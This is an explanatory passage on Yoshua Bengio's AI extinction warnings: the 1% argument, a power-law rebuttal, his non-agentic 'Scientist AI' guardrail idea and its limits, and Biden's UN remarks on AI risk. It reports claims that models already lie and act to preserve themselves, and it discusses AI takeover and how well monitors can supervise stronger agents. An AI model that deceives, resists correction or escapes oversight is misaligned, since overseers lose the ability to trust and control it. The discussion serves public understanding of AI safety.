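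Dates were also missing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported the warning for Fortune on 1 October 2025. The same article also appears dated 12 May 2026, so readers could mistake a seven-month-old interview for a new warning.

Bengio returned to the subject in June 2026, at a Bloomberg event. According to CEOInterviews' *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026), he listed lying, self-preservation and cyberattacks among the "red lines" that leading models had already crossed. Self-preserving behaviour meets part of the condition he described in 2025, but today's models are still a long way from meeting all of it, because it also requires machines that are much smarter than us.

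### Why 1% is too much

Bengio often separates how likely a disaster is from how bad it would be. In 2023 he called extinction a "hopefully, unlikely event" and preferred to speak of loss of control, because that covers a range of outcomes. He compared it to losing control of an animal, where the damage depends on how powerful the animal is. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Robert Wiblin that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly was unacceptable to him.

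The claim is that the stakes are high enough to justify action even at low odds. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Someone who sees only a short clip could mistake this for a forecast of 1% or a prediction of doom.

The argument still needs some evidence that the chance is as high as 1%, because otherwise any imaginable catastrophe would justify almost any precaution. One listener who commented on the podcast put the risk of extinction below one in a million per year over the next decade, about a thousandth of Bengio's 1% in total. The reasoning was that the sizes of disasters often follow a power law, also known as a Pareto distribution. Under such a law, the chance that a disaster which kills at least *x* people goes on to kill at least 10*x* is

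10<sup>−α</sup>

where α measures how quickly large disasters become rare. If α is 1, the chance is 10%. Getting from 8,000 deaths to 8 billion takes six tenfold steps, so only one in a million disasters of the smaller size would kill everyone.

This is a fair challenge, but it assumes that an AI takeover would be a bigger version of ordinary accidents. Bengio worries about an opponent that plans. If such an opponent could defeat the first few million people, it would probably be in a better position to defeat the rest, so each tenfold step would no longer cut the odds by 90%. We can't learn much about that case from past disasters. Bengio accepts that the risk is hard to quantify, because there are no previous extinctions of humanity to do statistics on, but he thinks it is dishonest to dismiss it for that reason.

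### Scientist AI

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build "non-agentic" AI, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. An agent chooses actions to reach a goal. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would be designed only to explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing any outcome. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

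The idea follows from what Bengio said about training in 2023. A system that tries to work out why people say things has less reason to copy their goals than one that imitates them. And if a system isn't rewarded for pleasing people, it has no reason to take control of the keyboard.

There are good reasons to doubt the Scientist AI plan. Companies want agents because agents get work done, and someone could turn a Scientist AI into one by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. Sutskever's point about chess also applies to the guardrail. To judge whether a strong program's move is dangerous, you need to see about as far ahead as the program does, so the Scientist AI would need to see about as far ahead as the agents it supervises. Even a perfect version would solve only the technical part of the problem, because someone who wants to build machines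 that have their own interests could choose not to use it.

Bengio has nonetheless become more hopeful. Fortune (2026) reported in January that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but that he was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. He still worries about what people will actually build. When he spoke to Wiblin a few months later, he wanted researchers to try several approaches because the stakes were so high. Anyone who shares the 2023 line about dice as his current view leaves out that he now thinks he has found a way forward.

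### Biden at the United Nations

Heads of government usually speak from a prepared text, so excerpts are easy to check. *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* records Joe Biden's last address there as US president, on 24 September 2024. He spoke for about 25 minutes, mostly about wars and competition with China, and ended with AI.

News reports highlighted Biden's line that AI brings "profound risks", and International Business Times' *Biden Warns Of AI 'Risks' During Final Speech To UN General Assembly* includes the rest of the sentence: "from deep fakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons". People might use AI to create all of these, and Bloomberg Law's *Biden Presses World Leaders to Counter AI's Most Extreme Risks* (2024) likewise describes his fear of bad actors. An engineered disease could kill a very large number of people, so Biden was talking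 about catastrophe, but he didn't describe machines escaping human control.

Biden's address of the year before is easier to misread. Fox Business' *President Biden warns UN to 'make sure' AI does not ‘govern us’* reports that he told the General Assembly in September 2023 that we need to govern AI and "not the other way around, having it govern us". In the 2023 transcript, he says this after calling for such technologies to be used as tools of opportunity rather than weapons of oppression, in a sentence about making AI safe before companies release it. The passage is mostly about governments and companies, though the quote alone sounds like Hinton's warning about a takeover. Biden may also have had loss of control in mind.

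In 2024 he mentioned jobs only in passing, saying that AI would change how we live, work and wage war. He also spoke of countries and companies racing towards uncertain frontiers, and warned against giving dictators better means of oppression. He asked the assembly for international standards that would make AI safe and share its benefits with poorer countries, and admitted that existing agreements were only a beginning.

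Bengio's proposals to Lovely were much more specific. He wanted governments to register large models and deregister any that broke safety rules. Countries that agreed on minimum standards would trade freely with one another and put up trade barriers against those that didn't, much as a border carbon tax penalizes polluters. He also wanted a public laboratory for joint safety research, modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to summarize the science for governments.

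Only the last of these has clearly happened, in the form of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned in November 2023 and Bengio has led since. The UN has also set up its own scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but neither can impose binding rules. In the United States, Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.
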